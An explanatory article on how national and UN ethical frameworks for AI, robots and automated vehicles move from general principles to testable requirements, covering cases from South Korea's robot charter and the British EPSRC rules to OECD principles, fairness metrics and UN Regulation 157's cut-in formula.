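# National and United Nations ethical frameworks for autonomous and AI systems: from principles to testable requirements

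## Principles, behavioural rules and testable requirements

Ethical frameworks for autonomous and AI systems are documents in which governments and international organisations set out how robots, self-driving vehicles, weapons and software ought to behave, and what their makers and users owe other people. Governments began publishing them in the late 2000s, and United Nations bodies followed. Most consist of short, general statements, such as that a system should respect privacy, treat people fairly and remain under human control. Engineers who have to build a system, and officials who have to decide whether it may be sold, need much more specific requirements. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a significant gap between the principles in the international frameworks and requirements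 concrete enough to verify.

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions in its surroundings without a person directing each one. A drone that picks its own route to a destination meets this definition, but one that a pilot steers by radio does not. Engineers use a similar definition. *Robotics* (2021), a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on the machine's current state and what it senses, without human intervention. A draft of the same vocabulary notes that autonomy comes in degrees, which an assessor can judge for a particular application by the quality of the machine's decisions and its independence.

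An ethical principle states in general terms what matters, such as fairness or human oversight, without naming a particular action. A behavioural rule states what a system must, may or must not do in a described situation. A testable requirement is a behavioural rule exact enough for a system to pass or fail it. It has a trigger (the event from which the response is timed), a measurable response, a limit on that response, and stated operating conditions.

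### Privacy and the care robot's camera

A robot that helps an older person at home with dressing and cooking needs a camera to recognise the person and notice a fall. Calinescu and colleagues point out that the camera raises questions about the privacy of the user and any bystanders. The wording below develops that concern from a principle into a test, using illustrative figures.

| Level | Wording |
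|---|---|
| Ethical principle | The robot respects people's privacy. |
| Behavioural rule | The robot does not film a person who is undressing. |
| Testable requirement | When a person begins to remove a garment covering the torso or hips, the camera feed stops within 0.5 seconds, in room lighting of 50 to 500 lux (a dim living room to a bright office), in at least 99% of cases. |
| Test | Volunteers undress in front of the robot 299 times in a furnished room. The robot passes if the feed stops in time on every occasion. |

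Turning the principle into a rule leaves out most of what "privacy" covers. The rule concerns images of a body, but not overheard telephone calls, the log of when the person goes to bed, or the letters lying open on the table. A user who minds less about the camera than about her son reading the log could fairly object that the designers have protected the wrong thing. The rule is also a flat prohibition. Some users would prefer a version that treats privacy as a matter of consent, in which the robot asks first. A nurse might dispute the rule because a person who loses her balance while undressing now falls unseen. The designers have to choose how to handle this, for example by adding an exception for falls or giving the user a wristband that detects them. Calinescu and colleagues regard full alignment with every relevant principle as typically unattainable, because the principles conflict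 in practice.

Whoever writes the requirement has to decide what counts as undressing. A definition that covers only the torso and hips leaves out removing a headscarf, yet some women consider their hair as private as anything the requirement protects. A more awkward problem is that a robot that recognises undressing through its camera has to film the beginning to know when to stop. At 30 images a second, a half-second delay leaves 15 images. A data-protection lawyer would ask whether "stops" means that the robot no longer transmits images, no longer stores them, or no longer takes them. The designers could avoid the 15 images by using a different trigger, such as the user telling the robot that she wants to change, but she would then be responsible for protecting her own privacy and may forget to do so.

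Someone who undresses twice a day does so 730 times a year, so a robot that only just meets the 99% limit will fail her about seven times a year. No principle of privacy settles whether that is acceptable, and the manufacturer, the user and her family may well disagree. The lighting range raises the same problem, because the requirement does not apply below 50 lux and plenty of people undress in the dark.

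Supporting a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence takes 299 independent trials without a failure. If the robot's true success rate were exactly 99%, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.99 to the power *n*, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 299. Raising the limit to 99.9% would take 2,995 trials without a failure, which is a strong commercial reason to keep it at 99%. The choice of volunteers can matter more than their number. If only ten of the 299 trials involve people who undress sitting in a wheelchair, ten successes out of ten support, at the same confidence, only a rate of at least about 74% for them. A robot whose camera never switches on would also pass every trial, so a second requirement is needed, perhaps that the feed resumes within ten seconds once the person has dressed.

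Despite these losses, the requirement can be checked and enforced in ways that the principle cannot. Two laboratories working separately can test the same robot and reach the same verdict, a buyer can write the requirement into a contract, and a user whose robot keeps filming can show that it is defective. People can also debate the choices behind the requirement because they are written down. If the text says only that the robot "respects people's privacy", the software's developers still make those choices, but nobody outside the company sees them.

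Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its stated requirements, from validation, which checks that those requirements are the right ones. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* describes verification as proving, by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration, that a product meets each "shall" statement in the approved requirements. Validation shows that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment and meets the expectations of customers and other stakeholders. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes a shorter version from 1984 by the software engineer Barry Boehm, in which validation means asking "am I building the right product?" and verification means asking "am I building the product right?"

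The care robot could pass verification and fail validation. Suppose it succeeds in all 299 trials, but nothing on its casing shows when the feed has stopped. The user sees a lens pointing at her and starts undressing behind a locked bathroom door, where the robot cannot help her if she falls. More trials of the half-second limit would not reveal this problem. Someone has to observe users at home, or ask them, and then rewrite the requirement. Most ethical disputes about a system are about validation, and a certificate of verification does not settle them.

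### Who issues the texts, and with what force

Whoever writes the text makes the choices in the camera example, and the bodies that write such texts differ a good deal in what they can demand. Soft law consists of agreed rules or principles that carry political weight but no legal obligation. A binding instrument is a treaty, protocol, law or regulation that creates legal duties. Within a country, a ministry or an expert committee can publish guidelines on its own authority, but these usually remain soft law unless a legislature makes them binding. For a care robot meant for use in the European Union, Calinescu and colleagues treat the principles of UNESCO and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, as general guidance, and the EU's AI Act and data-protection regulation as mandatory.

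UNESCO, the UN's specialised agency for education, science and culture, has its own member states and constitution. Its General Conference, where each member has one vote, can adopt recommendations and conventions. Under the *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), a recommendation needs a simple majority and a convention needs two thirds. According to the *Rules of Procedure concerning recommendations to Member States and international conventions*, a recommendation sets out principles and norms and "invites" states to apply them, whereas a convention goes to states for ratification. If a draft convention wins a simple majority but not two thirds, the Conference may convert it into a recommendation.

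UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, like the agency's other recommendations, has limited legal consequences. Every member must submit it to its competent national authorities within a year and later report on what it has done. A government can meet these duties by considering the text and reporting that it has done very little. Right to Education's *UNESCO instruments* describes the agency's recommendations on education as non-binding, though states are politically and morally obliged to implement them. This is a fair description of soft law generally.

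All UN member states sit in the General Assembly. Its resolutions are recommendations, except those on the UN's own budget and organisation. In a typical resolution, the Assembly "calls upon" all states that have not yet joined the UN's weapons convention to do so as soon as possible, but a state that stays out breaks no obligation. A large vote in favour shows where most governments stand, which can put pressure on the rest.

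The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can produce binding law. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, it is a framework treaty with general provisions, and the prohibitions are in five protocols covering, for example, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Any party may propose another protocol. The parties adopted the one on blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had used such weapons. This precedent has given advocates of a ban on lethal autonomous weapon systems (in the UN talks, weapons able to identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention) reason to look to the CCW.

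Its difficulty is the consensus rule, under which a text is adopted only if no participating state objects. The rule governs the drafting as well as the final decision. The expert group on autonomous weapons had a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "by consensus" and "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), that is, without settling whether the instrument would be legally binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that in November 2026 opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, kept the 128 parties from opening treaty negotiations. The experts received two more years to draft, and the instrument's legal form remained undecided.

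Vehicle regulation works quite differently, although it too takes place in Geneva under the UN. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations belongs to the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but any UN member may take part, and manufacturers and non-governmental organisations attend. Its main legal basis is a treaty of 1958, which the United Nations (2016) published in revised form. A committee of the treaty's parties draws up each regulation, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one fifth of the parties object within six months. UNECE's *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2019) gives 56 parties at that date, so that it would have taken 12 objections to stop a regulation, against a single one in the weapons talks. (The comparison flatters small states a little. The European Union votes with the number of its member states and could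 block a regulation by itself.)

A state that dislikes a regulation also has less reason to block it, because it can decline to apply it, or stop applying it after giving a year's notice. But once a state applies a regulation, it must refuse approval to vehicle types that do not meet the conditions, and it must accept approvals from other states applying the regulation without demanding further tests. If a product on the market fails to meet the technical requirements, the state that approved it normally has three months to get the fault corrected before it must withdraw the approval.

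Under the 1958 treaty, each regulation must also include technical requirements, framed in terms of performance wherever appropriate, and the test methods by which a manufacturer demonstrates that performance. A regulation that only required cars to be driven considerately around pedestrians would not meet these terms. Anyone who brings an ethical concern to this forum must therefore propose, or be willing to negotiate, something like the lower half of the camera table, whereas UNESCO's procedure has no such requirement.

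Legal force and testability are nevertheless separate properties. The EU's data-protection regulation legally obliges companies to process personal data fairly, but it sets no measurable threshold for fairness. A robot maker may run the 299 trials although no law requires them. The first protocol of the weapons convention comes close to having both properties. It prohibits weapons designed to injure by fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the human body, and a laboratory can X-ray a fragment. There is no comparable test for "meaningful human control", the phrase at the centre of the campaign for rules on autonomous weapons. The question for each framework since the late 2000s is which of its principles anyone turned into requirements that a system can fail, how they did so, and how much of each principle the requirements leave out.

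## The first national principles, 2007 to 2019

In March 2007 South Korea's Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy drafted a Robot Ethics Charter, one of the earliest government codes of its kind. In 2010 a British group wrote five rules for people who design, sell and use robots. By 2019 the subject had widened from robots to AI in general, and Japan, the OECD, China and Australia issued principles between March and November of that year.

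### South Korea's robot charter

Reuters' *South Korean government outlines an ethical code that will protect robots* (2007) reported a government forecast that every family would have a domestic robot by 2020. A task force of 12 scientists, doctors and psychologists was drafting a charter of standards to protect humans from harm and robots from abuse. Reuters expected the charter to follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which the novelist Isaac Asimov introduced in a 1942 story. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they would cause such harm, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the other laws.

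The Korean ministry planned standards for users and manufacturers as well as ethical standards to be programmed into the robots, according to National Geographic News' *Robot Code of Ethics to Prevent Android Abuse, Protect Humans* (2007), whereas Asimov had placed every duty on the machine. Hwang and Park (2020), in *The Threat of AI and Our Response*, compared the seven-chapter draft with six later Korean codes. They found that the draft covered human dignity, the use of data, human control and responsibility, but not discrimination, malfunctions or explaining a decision, which several of the later codes covered.

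The ministry also had a commercial aim. Its robot industry director said in Dawn's *S. Korea on way to becoming full-fledged robot producer* that the charter "reflects our determination to secure the upper hand" in service robots. Kerr (2007) complained in *Minding The Machines* that the hype distracted people from the more important question of whether robots should take over human roles at all.

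Korea's legislature gave the charter a legal basis before anyone had agreed on its text. The *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act* (2008) defines it as a code of conduct for people who develop, manufacture and use intelligent robots, so by then the charter no longer placed duties on the robots themselves. Under the Act, the government "may" enact the charter and "shall" prepare measures to spread it. The government never enacted it. Most Korean robots worked in factories, where the public seldom encountered them, and attention later shifted to AI. A group of academics published a revised draft in 2018, also without success.

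The version of the Act promulgated in October 2025 still contained the provision on the charter, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's listing. By then the government was working on AI principles instead. Money Today (2026) reported that the science ministry planned to finalise a new set in August 2026 and follow it with checklists for companies. An AI safety manager at Kakao, a Korean internet company, objected to the clause on disclosing training data because it might influence unsettled legislation.

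### Britain moves the duties to people

In September 2010 two British research councils, including the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), held a retreat on robotics for engineers, lawyers, social scientists and artists. Bryson (2016), who took part, recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that officials worried the British public might reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. The councils did not ask for a document, but the academics wanted something to show for their time. Their five rules went online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) published them in a journal article, *Principles of robotics*.

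The group rejected Asimov's laws partly because they would not work. A robot cannot know every way in which a person might come to harm, or obey every order when even people misunderstand instructions. Boden and colleagues objected more strongly that the laws treat robots "as if they were people", although humans design and use robots and must therefore be the subjects of any law. Edwards, a technology lawyer who attended, called her early draft "Three Laws for Roboticists" (Edwards, 2010).

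Bryson explains how the group converted each of Asimov's laws. The ban on killing became a ban on designing robots as weapons, because a tool cannot be responsible for a death. Even obedience implies moral agency, so the duty to obey orders became a duty for people to keep robots within the law. Self-preservation became product safety, since a robot has no self to preserve. The group added rules on deception and legal responsibility because its members worried that companies and governments could otherwise escape blame by presenting a robot as the responsible party.

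| Rule, shortened | Who has to act | Practical measures in the commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Do not design robots solely or primarily to kill or harm humans, except for national security. | Designers | None specific; the group compares robots with guns and knives |
| Design and operate robots to comply with existing law and rights, including privacy. | Designers, owners and users | Off-switches; limits on how long data is kept |
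| Design robots by processes that assure safety and security. | Manufacturers | Product standards and software tests; no weapons for self-defence |
| Do not deceive vulnerable users in order to exploit them; make the robot's machine nature transparent. | Designers and manufacturers | A visible bar code, or a register of what each robot does |
| Make it possible to find out who is legally responsible for a robot. | Manufacturers and owners | A licence and register, as for cars |

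None of these is a testable requirement. The rule on responsibility comes closest, because a regulator can check whether a register returns a name. For example, it could require that, for 99 of every 100 delivery robots, anyone who enters the number on the casing gets the responsible person's name within two minutes (these figures are invented). This test would leave out part of the principle, because the registered owner may not be at fault. Boden and colleagues accept that a designer and a user may share liability when a design flaw combines with a user's modification. A public register could also reveal to strangers that a care robot's owner needs care.

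The group found the rule on deception the hardest to word, and its two versions do not quite match. The "semi-legal" version, summarised in the table, concerns deceptive design. The version for general readers is that nobody should use "the illusion of emotions and intent" to exploit vulnerable users. Suppose a toy clearly labelled as a machine pleads with a lonely owner to buy it accessories. Its maker could argue that the label satisfies the semi-legal wording, but the toy plainly breaches the general readers' version. Some roboticists objected that a companion robot has to deceive people to relieve their loneliness. Bryson replies that this claim needs to be tested by experiment, and that people form strong attachments to fictional characters without being deceived.

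The exception for national security was a compromise. According to Bryson, most of those present leaned towards pacifism, but armies were already using robots, and the group feared it would lose influence if it opened with a principle everyone knew to be false. Other critics thought the rules too simple. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, argued that replacing human action with robot action may change how people assign responsibility, so existing law may need to develop. Gning, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of the EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, found that the rules overlap and are arguably insufficient.

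The rules had no legal force, and Boden and colleagues describe them as a contribution to debate. Bryson counts them as policy because a substantial part of the affected community agreed to them and a public body published them. She wanted them to become law but had "yet to discover the process" for doing it.

### National AI principles in 2019

By 2019 governments were writing principles for software that sorts job applicants or approves loans, as well as for machines that move. Japan's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, which a government innovation council adopted in March 2019, are largely a programme for society and the state. The seven principles include education and fair competition alongside privacy, security and fairness. The education principle concerns what ministries do, so a computer program could hardly breach it. The council left it to developers and operators to write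 more specific principles.

An expert committee set up by China's Ministry of Science and Technology published eight principles in June. They apply to developers, users and others involved with AI, and the first is "harmony and friendliness". Under the principle on safety and controllability, AI systems should "gradually" become auditable, traceable and trustworthy, so a system that nobody can audit today does not breach it.

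The Australian government published eight voluntary principles in November for organisations that design, develop or use AI. Under the most distinctive, contestability, people should have a timely process for challenging an AI system that significantly affects them. This is nearly a behavioural rule, with a trigger (a significant effect) and a response (a process for challenging the system), but "timely" sets no deadline. If a bank answers 95% of challenges to refused loans within 30 days, no one can tell from the principle whether it complies.

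All three sets were soft law, and they differed enough that a company working in all three countries had three lists to reconcile.

### A common list from the OECD and the G20

In May 2019, the OECD's 36 members and six other states adopted a Recommendation on AI, which gave them a shared list of five principles. These cover inclusive growth and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness and safety; and accountability. They apply to "AI actors", the organisations and individuals with an active part in a system's life, from design to operation. Five further recommendations concern government policy, such as investing in research and preparing workers for change.

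A month later the G20, the group of large economies that includes China, Russia and India, endorsed the five principles but only "took note" of the policy recommendations. China had therefore accepted the same principles as the United States and the European Union, though the G20 described the whole text as non-binding.

Bryson regards the five OECD principles as essentially the British five in a slightly different order, with human well-being in place of the rule on weapons. Their general purpose is the same, but some of the duties changed. In the British rules, "transparency" means that people can find out that a robot is a machine and what its makers built it to do. Under the OECD text, people affected by an AI system should also be able to understand its output and challenge it. A chatbot that discloses that it is a machine but refuses a loan without giving a reason would satisfy the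 British rule and fail the OECD principle.

The OECD revised the principles in May 2024, after systems that generate text and images had come into wide use. It added a reference to misinformation and gave more weight to environmental sustainability. It also added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. This clause is easier to test than most because an inspector can check whether a system has a shutdown mechanism. But it sets no time limit for the shutdown, and whether harm is "undue" remains a matter of judgement.

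### What the surveys counted

By the time the OECD published its list, there were so many others that researchers had begun to count them. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) covered 84 documents from governments, companies and other bodies, found through web searches and existing collections. The researchers coded the contents by hand and grouped the statements under 11 principles. No principle appeared in every document. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

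The later *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa and colleagues, 2023) covers 200 documents and identifies 17 recurring principles. Transparency is again the most common, appearing in more than four fifths of the documents. The paper groups transparency, explainability and auditability under one heading, which makes agreement look greater than it is. For example, a label on a robot and a full record of a program's decisions would both count under that heading.

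The samples were uneven as well. Hwang and Park counted 117 codes worldwide, of which 58 came from Europe, 39 from the United States and Canada, and 18 from Asia. They knew of seven Korean codes but counted only Kakao's, because the databases they used favoured English. Jobin and colleagues likewise read only a few European languages. The apparent worldwide agreement is therefore partly agreement among people who publish in English.

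A count also depends on what the reader takes to be a principle. The EU's 2019 guidelines name fairness as one of four ethical principles, but Rees and Müller (2022), in *All that glitters is not gold*, recorded it as absent from the EU's principles when they compared documents from Google, the British government, the EU and the engineers' association IEEE. They had apparently counted the broader headings above the four principles, which require AI to be lawful, ethical and robust.

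Jobin and colleagues found that documents often used the same word with different meanings. Some called on companies to build "trust", while others warned users against trusting AI too much. Documents that discussed responsibility disagreed about whether only humans could be accountable or AI systems could be too, a question the British group thought it had settled in 2010.

"Fairness" is the hardest principle to write a test for, because it has more than one reasonable definition. The best-known case is COMPAS, a program that several American states used to estimate whether an offender would commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had wrongly rated 44.9% of the black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of the white defendants who did not reoffend. The program's maker replied that a given score meant about the same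 likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

A simplified example shows why a program may be unable to satisfy both. In one group of 1,000 people, 500 go on to reoffend, and in another group of 1,000, 200 do. In both groups, the program flags 70% of those who will reoffend, and 70% of the people it flags go on to reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
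| People flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 150 of 500 (30%) | 60 of 800 (7.5%) |

The program meets a requirement that flags be equally reliable in both groups, but fails a requirement that people who will not reoffend face the same risk of a wrongful flag in either group. When the groups reoffend at different rates, no program that makes mistakes can be equal on all three measures: the reliability of a flag, the share of reoffenders caught and the share of others wrongly flagged. Sixty-eight documents include justice or fairness, but agreement on the word does not settle which of these measures should be equal.

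### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt drew a more general conclusion in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). Many AI codes resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, which are respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. He argued that such principles work in medicine because of the support around them, and that AI development lacked this support in four respects.

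Doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers mostly work for companies whose duties are to their shareholders. The maker of a care robot may profit from data that the user would rather keep private, and its engineers have no professional duty to put the user's interests first.

Medicine also has a long professional history, from the Hippocratic Oath to modern codes that doctors have revised after scandals, which has produced a fairly detailed description of a good doctor. Developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable tradition. Their associations publish codes, but these are short and recent.

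Hospitals have ways of turning principles into decisions, such as ethics committees, review of research on patients, and detailed clinical guidance. Rees and Müller add that clinicians seldom decide a case directly from principles and instead rely on institutional policies. In 2019 AI developers had few such methods and little evidence that any of them worked.

The last difference is accountability. A negligent doctor can be sued or lose the licence to practise, but a developer needs no licence, and a company that breaks its own AI principles usually faces no penalty. Mittelstadt recommended licensing the developers of high-risk systems and holding organisations to account as well as individuals. He also warned that agreement on broad principles can hide political disagreement, because people with opposed views of fairness can all endorse it as a principle.

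The comparison with medicine is persuasive about codes for individual developers, but less persuasive about what AI needs. Car engineers swear no oath and owe no special loyalty to passengers, but a car must pass technical tests before its maker may sell it. The British group took this approach when it classed robots as products. If product law can regulate AI adequately, AI may not need a profession like medicine, although someone still has to write the tests.

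### The defenders' reply and the record to 2019

Defenders of principles argue that they put a subject on the political agenda and give legislators a vocabulary, and that law comes later, which is a more modest claim than Mittelstadt's title might suggest. Bryson compares policy documents to a rudder that prevents dithering. Burri (2022), in *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, describes how ethical norms spread into national law without passing through a treaty. His main evidence dates from 2021, but some of the steps he traces were visible by 2019. In 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on robotics that included a code of ethics for researchers and put pressure on the European Commission to propose legislation. In 2018 a committee of Britain's House of Lords recommended an AI code that could become a basis for statutory regulation if necessary.

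Boden and colleagues report that BS 8611, a British Standard from 2016, incorporated the British rules, and Bryson notes that it lists deception as a hazard. An engineer who follows the standard therefore has to consider deception in a risk assessment, along with physical hazards such as trapped fingers. The standard is voluntary guidance, but it is much closer to engineering practice than the original rule.

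Defenders of such principles can cite privacy as a precedent with a longer history. The OECD adopted non-binding privacy guidelines in 1980, and many countries' data-protection laws later drew on them. The EU's first data-protection directive followed in 1995. Principles published in 2019 could hardly have had a similar effect by the end of that year. The precedent is imperfect, though, because Sweden and a few other countries had already passed data-protection laws in the 1970s, and the guidelines partly summarised those laws.

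The evidence to 2019 favours Mittelstadt on daily practice. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to make a series of ethical decisions, and told some of them to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a leading computing society. The answers of those told to consider it did not differ detectably from those of a control group. The study used written scenarios rather than real work, but it tested the most direct way a code could change behaviour. Governments did not always act on their codes either. Hwang and Park call it ironic that South Korea, whose codes respond fairly well to the threat of lethal AI weapons, had been developing an armed robot for its northern border since 2006.

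It is also hard to show that a set of principles caused a later law. From July 2019, California banned using undisclosed bots to mislead people online in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The law is close to the British rule on deception, and a company can be caught breaking it. But alarm about bots in the 2016 presidential election is enough to explain the law without British influence.

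By 2019, governments had made more progress towards usable rules where they had narrowed the subject. Germany's 2017 ethical rules covered only automated driving, Canada's 2019 directive only automated decisions by federal departments, and Singapore's 2019 framework only companies that deploy AI.

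## Automated driving: from ethical rules to numerical limits, 2017 to 2026

Germany's transport ministry (BMVI) appointed an ethics commission on automated driving in 2016, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. Its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, a consumer advocate, the president of the country's main motoring club, and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (BMVI, 2017), contains 20 rules on subjects ranging from liability and hacking to driving lessons. Some of these rules now have counterparts in law that an inspector can check by measuring times and distances.

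### The German rules on unavoidable accidents

The Commission's basic condition for licensing automated cars is that they can be expected to cause less harm than human drivers. The cars should also drive defensively, so that they seldom have to choose between two harms. Three rules cover the cases where that choice is unavoidable.

Under Rule 7, a car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The Commission knew that the rule could sometimes lead to greater harm. For example, a car that swerves to avoid a cyclist and hits a road tanker may cause an oil spill that harms many more people. The Commission kept the rule because engineers could implement it and it would reduce harm in most cases.

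Rule 8 concerns true dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another. In the report's example, a human driver on a hillside road with children playing ahead could go over the cliff or risk killing the children. If a programmer settles the matter in advance, someone who has not seen the situation decides whether the driver dies. German law on such cases is also hard to program, because a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may find afterwards that the driver was not culpable. The Commission concluded that nobody can standardise these decisions or program them in an ethically unquestionable way.

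Rule 9 prohibits any distinction between potential victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids "offsetting" victims, that is, sacrificing one person to save several, and bars people who create the risks of driving from sacrificing people who have no part in it. However, it allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

The Commission reconciled the last two points by comparing programming that minimises casualties to compulsory vaccination. Vaccination harms a few people, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be, and it lowers the risk for everyone. Programming that minimises casualties is in each person's interest if it reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure". The comparison gives programmers limited help, because all programming happens before anyone knows who the victims will be, and a car programmed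 this way will eventually steer towards one person to avoid three. The Commission did not reach a consensus on cases where several people are already in immediate danger, and recommended further study.

### What entered German law

The federal government adopted an action plan to implement the rules in August 2017, as Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* (2017) reported. Four years later, Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. The government's bill, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires each vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must consider what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering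 one life or another, it must not weight those lives by personal characteristics. The explanatory memorandum credits the Commission and cites rule 7.

The law also requires that the vehicle be able to bring itself to a safe state without help, and that a human supervisor be able to deactivate it at any time. The owner must store 13 kinds of data, including when the automated function was on. The manufacturer must protect the vehicle against attacks and explain the vehicle's privacy settings in plain language.

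The clause on accident avoidance prohibits weighting by personal features but omits the ban on offsetting victims and does not mention numbers. A car programmed to hit one person and spare three would seem to comply with it, although a German court might still object on constitutional grounds. The protection of uninvolved people was adopted only in a weaker form. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the ordinance with the technical details, requires that the protection of other people not rank below that of the occupants. Suppose a car with failed brakes can either hit a wall, killing its passenger, or mount the pavement, killing a pedestrian. Rule 9 forbids sacrificing the pedestrian, but the ordinance requires only that the car rank the two equally, which leaves open what it should do.

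In practice, the ordinance settles many such cases with simple rules for braking and swerving. If a collision is unavoidable, the vehicle must brake to lose as much speed as possible while taking its occupants into account, and braking takes priority over a swerve that would no longer succeed. It may swerve only if this does not endanger anyone else. A car that brakes in its lane regardless of who is in front of it does not select by age or gender, but it still follows a fixed program for a dilemma, one that favours the person on the pavement over the person in the lane.

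### Turning a careful driver into a formula

The most exact limits come from the UN's vehicle forum, which adopted Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping in June 2020. These systems steer and brake on motorways while the driver does something else, but the driver must take over when the system signals. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the amended version in force since January 2023, raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h.

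Where the regulation sets no specific limit, the system must minimise risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could, according to the text in the legal database Lexploria. An annex gives numerical models of such drivers. In one, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge that a neighbouring car is moving over, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and a further 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of about 7.6 m/s².

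For a car that cuts in from the next lane, the regulation sets a limit of its own. Time to collision is the gap between the two cars divided by the difference in their speeds. The clock starts at "lane intrusion", when the other car's front wheel is 30 centimetres past the lane marking. The system must avoid a collision whenever

time to collision > *v* ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. Two further conditions apply. The other car must keep its speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before lane intrusion.

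The time in the formula is the sum of two distances divided by *v*, the difference in speed. The automated car closes the gap by *v* × 0.35 metres while its brakes are coming on, then by another *v*² ÷ 12 metres while braking at 6 m/s² until the difference in speed is gone. If the automated car is 10 m/s (36 km/h) faster, the two distances are 3.5 and 8.3 metres, so it must avoid a collision when the gap is more than 11.8 metres, or 1.18 seconds. At 20 m/s the limit is 40.3 metres, or 2.02 seconds. The gap more than triples when the difference in speed doubles from 10 to 20 m/s, because the braking distance grows with the square of that difference.

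This requirement is fully testable because a technician can send a dummy car into the lane 12 metres ahead of the test car and see whether the test car hits it.

The formula is also stricter than the model driver in some but not all conditions. If the model driver notices the movement exactly 0.72 seconds before lane intrusion (a simplification), that driver needs a gap of about 14 metres at a speed difference of 10 m/s, while the machine needs 11.8. At 20 m/s, the driver needs about 41 metres and the machine about 40. The machine reacts sooner, but the formula assumes gentler braking, which matters more as the difference in speed grows.

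Each constant reflects a judgement about who should bear a risk. Many cars can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road, and with that figure the limit at 10 m/s would fall from 11.8 to 9.8 metres. People who cut in closely would be safer, but the automated car's passengers would have a rougher ride and the driver behind would have less time to react. The 0.72 seconds works much like a principle of fault, since a driver who swerves in without warning loses the protection of the fixed limit. The formula also does not distinguish between types of vehicle. A motorcyclist and a lorry driver get the same 11.8 metres, which respects the ban on distinguishing people by personal features, but the motorcyclist is far more likely to die if the system fails.

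Governments, not an ethics committee, chose these numbers as a compromise, with industry taking part in the discussions. The papers from early 2020 listed on *UN Regulation No. 157*, a page on the vehicle-rule tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, include a Japanese proposal for cut-in thresholds and manufacturers' comments on braking limits. A session report on the same site shows that the terms of the formula were still open when Germany explained its reasons for the cut-in requirements.

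The German ordinance applies almost the same formula to driverless vehicles. For a car with belted passengers, its figures give 0.25 seconds instead of 0.35, so the limit at 10 m/s is 10.8 metres. For a shuttle with standing passengers, the ordinance assumes braking of only 2.4 m/s², because they could fall, and the limit rises to 22.4 metres. If a driver cuts in 15 metres ahead, the ordinance therefore requires the car to avoid a collision, but not the shuttle. It protects the standing passengers partly at the expense of the people in front of them. That may well be right, but the need for such a choice is not apparent from the words "human life enjoys top priority".

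### The UN regulation of 2026

Regulation 157 could rely on fixed numbers because it covers one task on one kind of road. On 24 June 2026 the same forum adopted Regulation 185, which covers vehicles that perform the whole driving task. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind. It applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The forum also adopted a parallel text for countries, such as the United States, that do not belong to the 1958 treaty on vehicle approvals. Regulation 185 was not yet in force in December 2026, but the British government expected it to take effect early in 2027.

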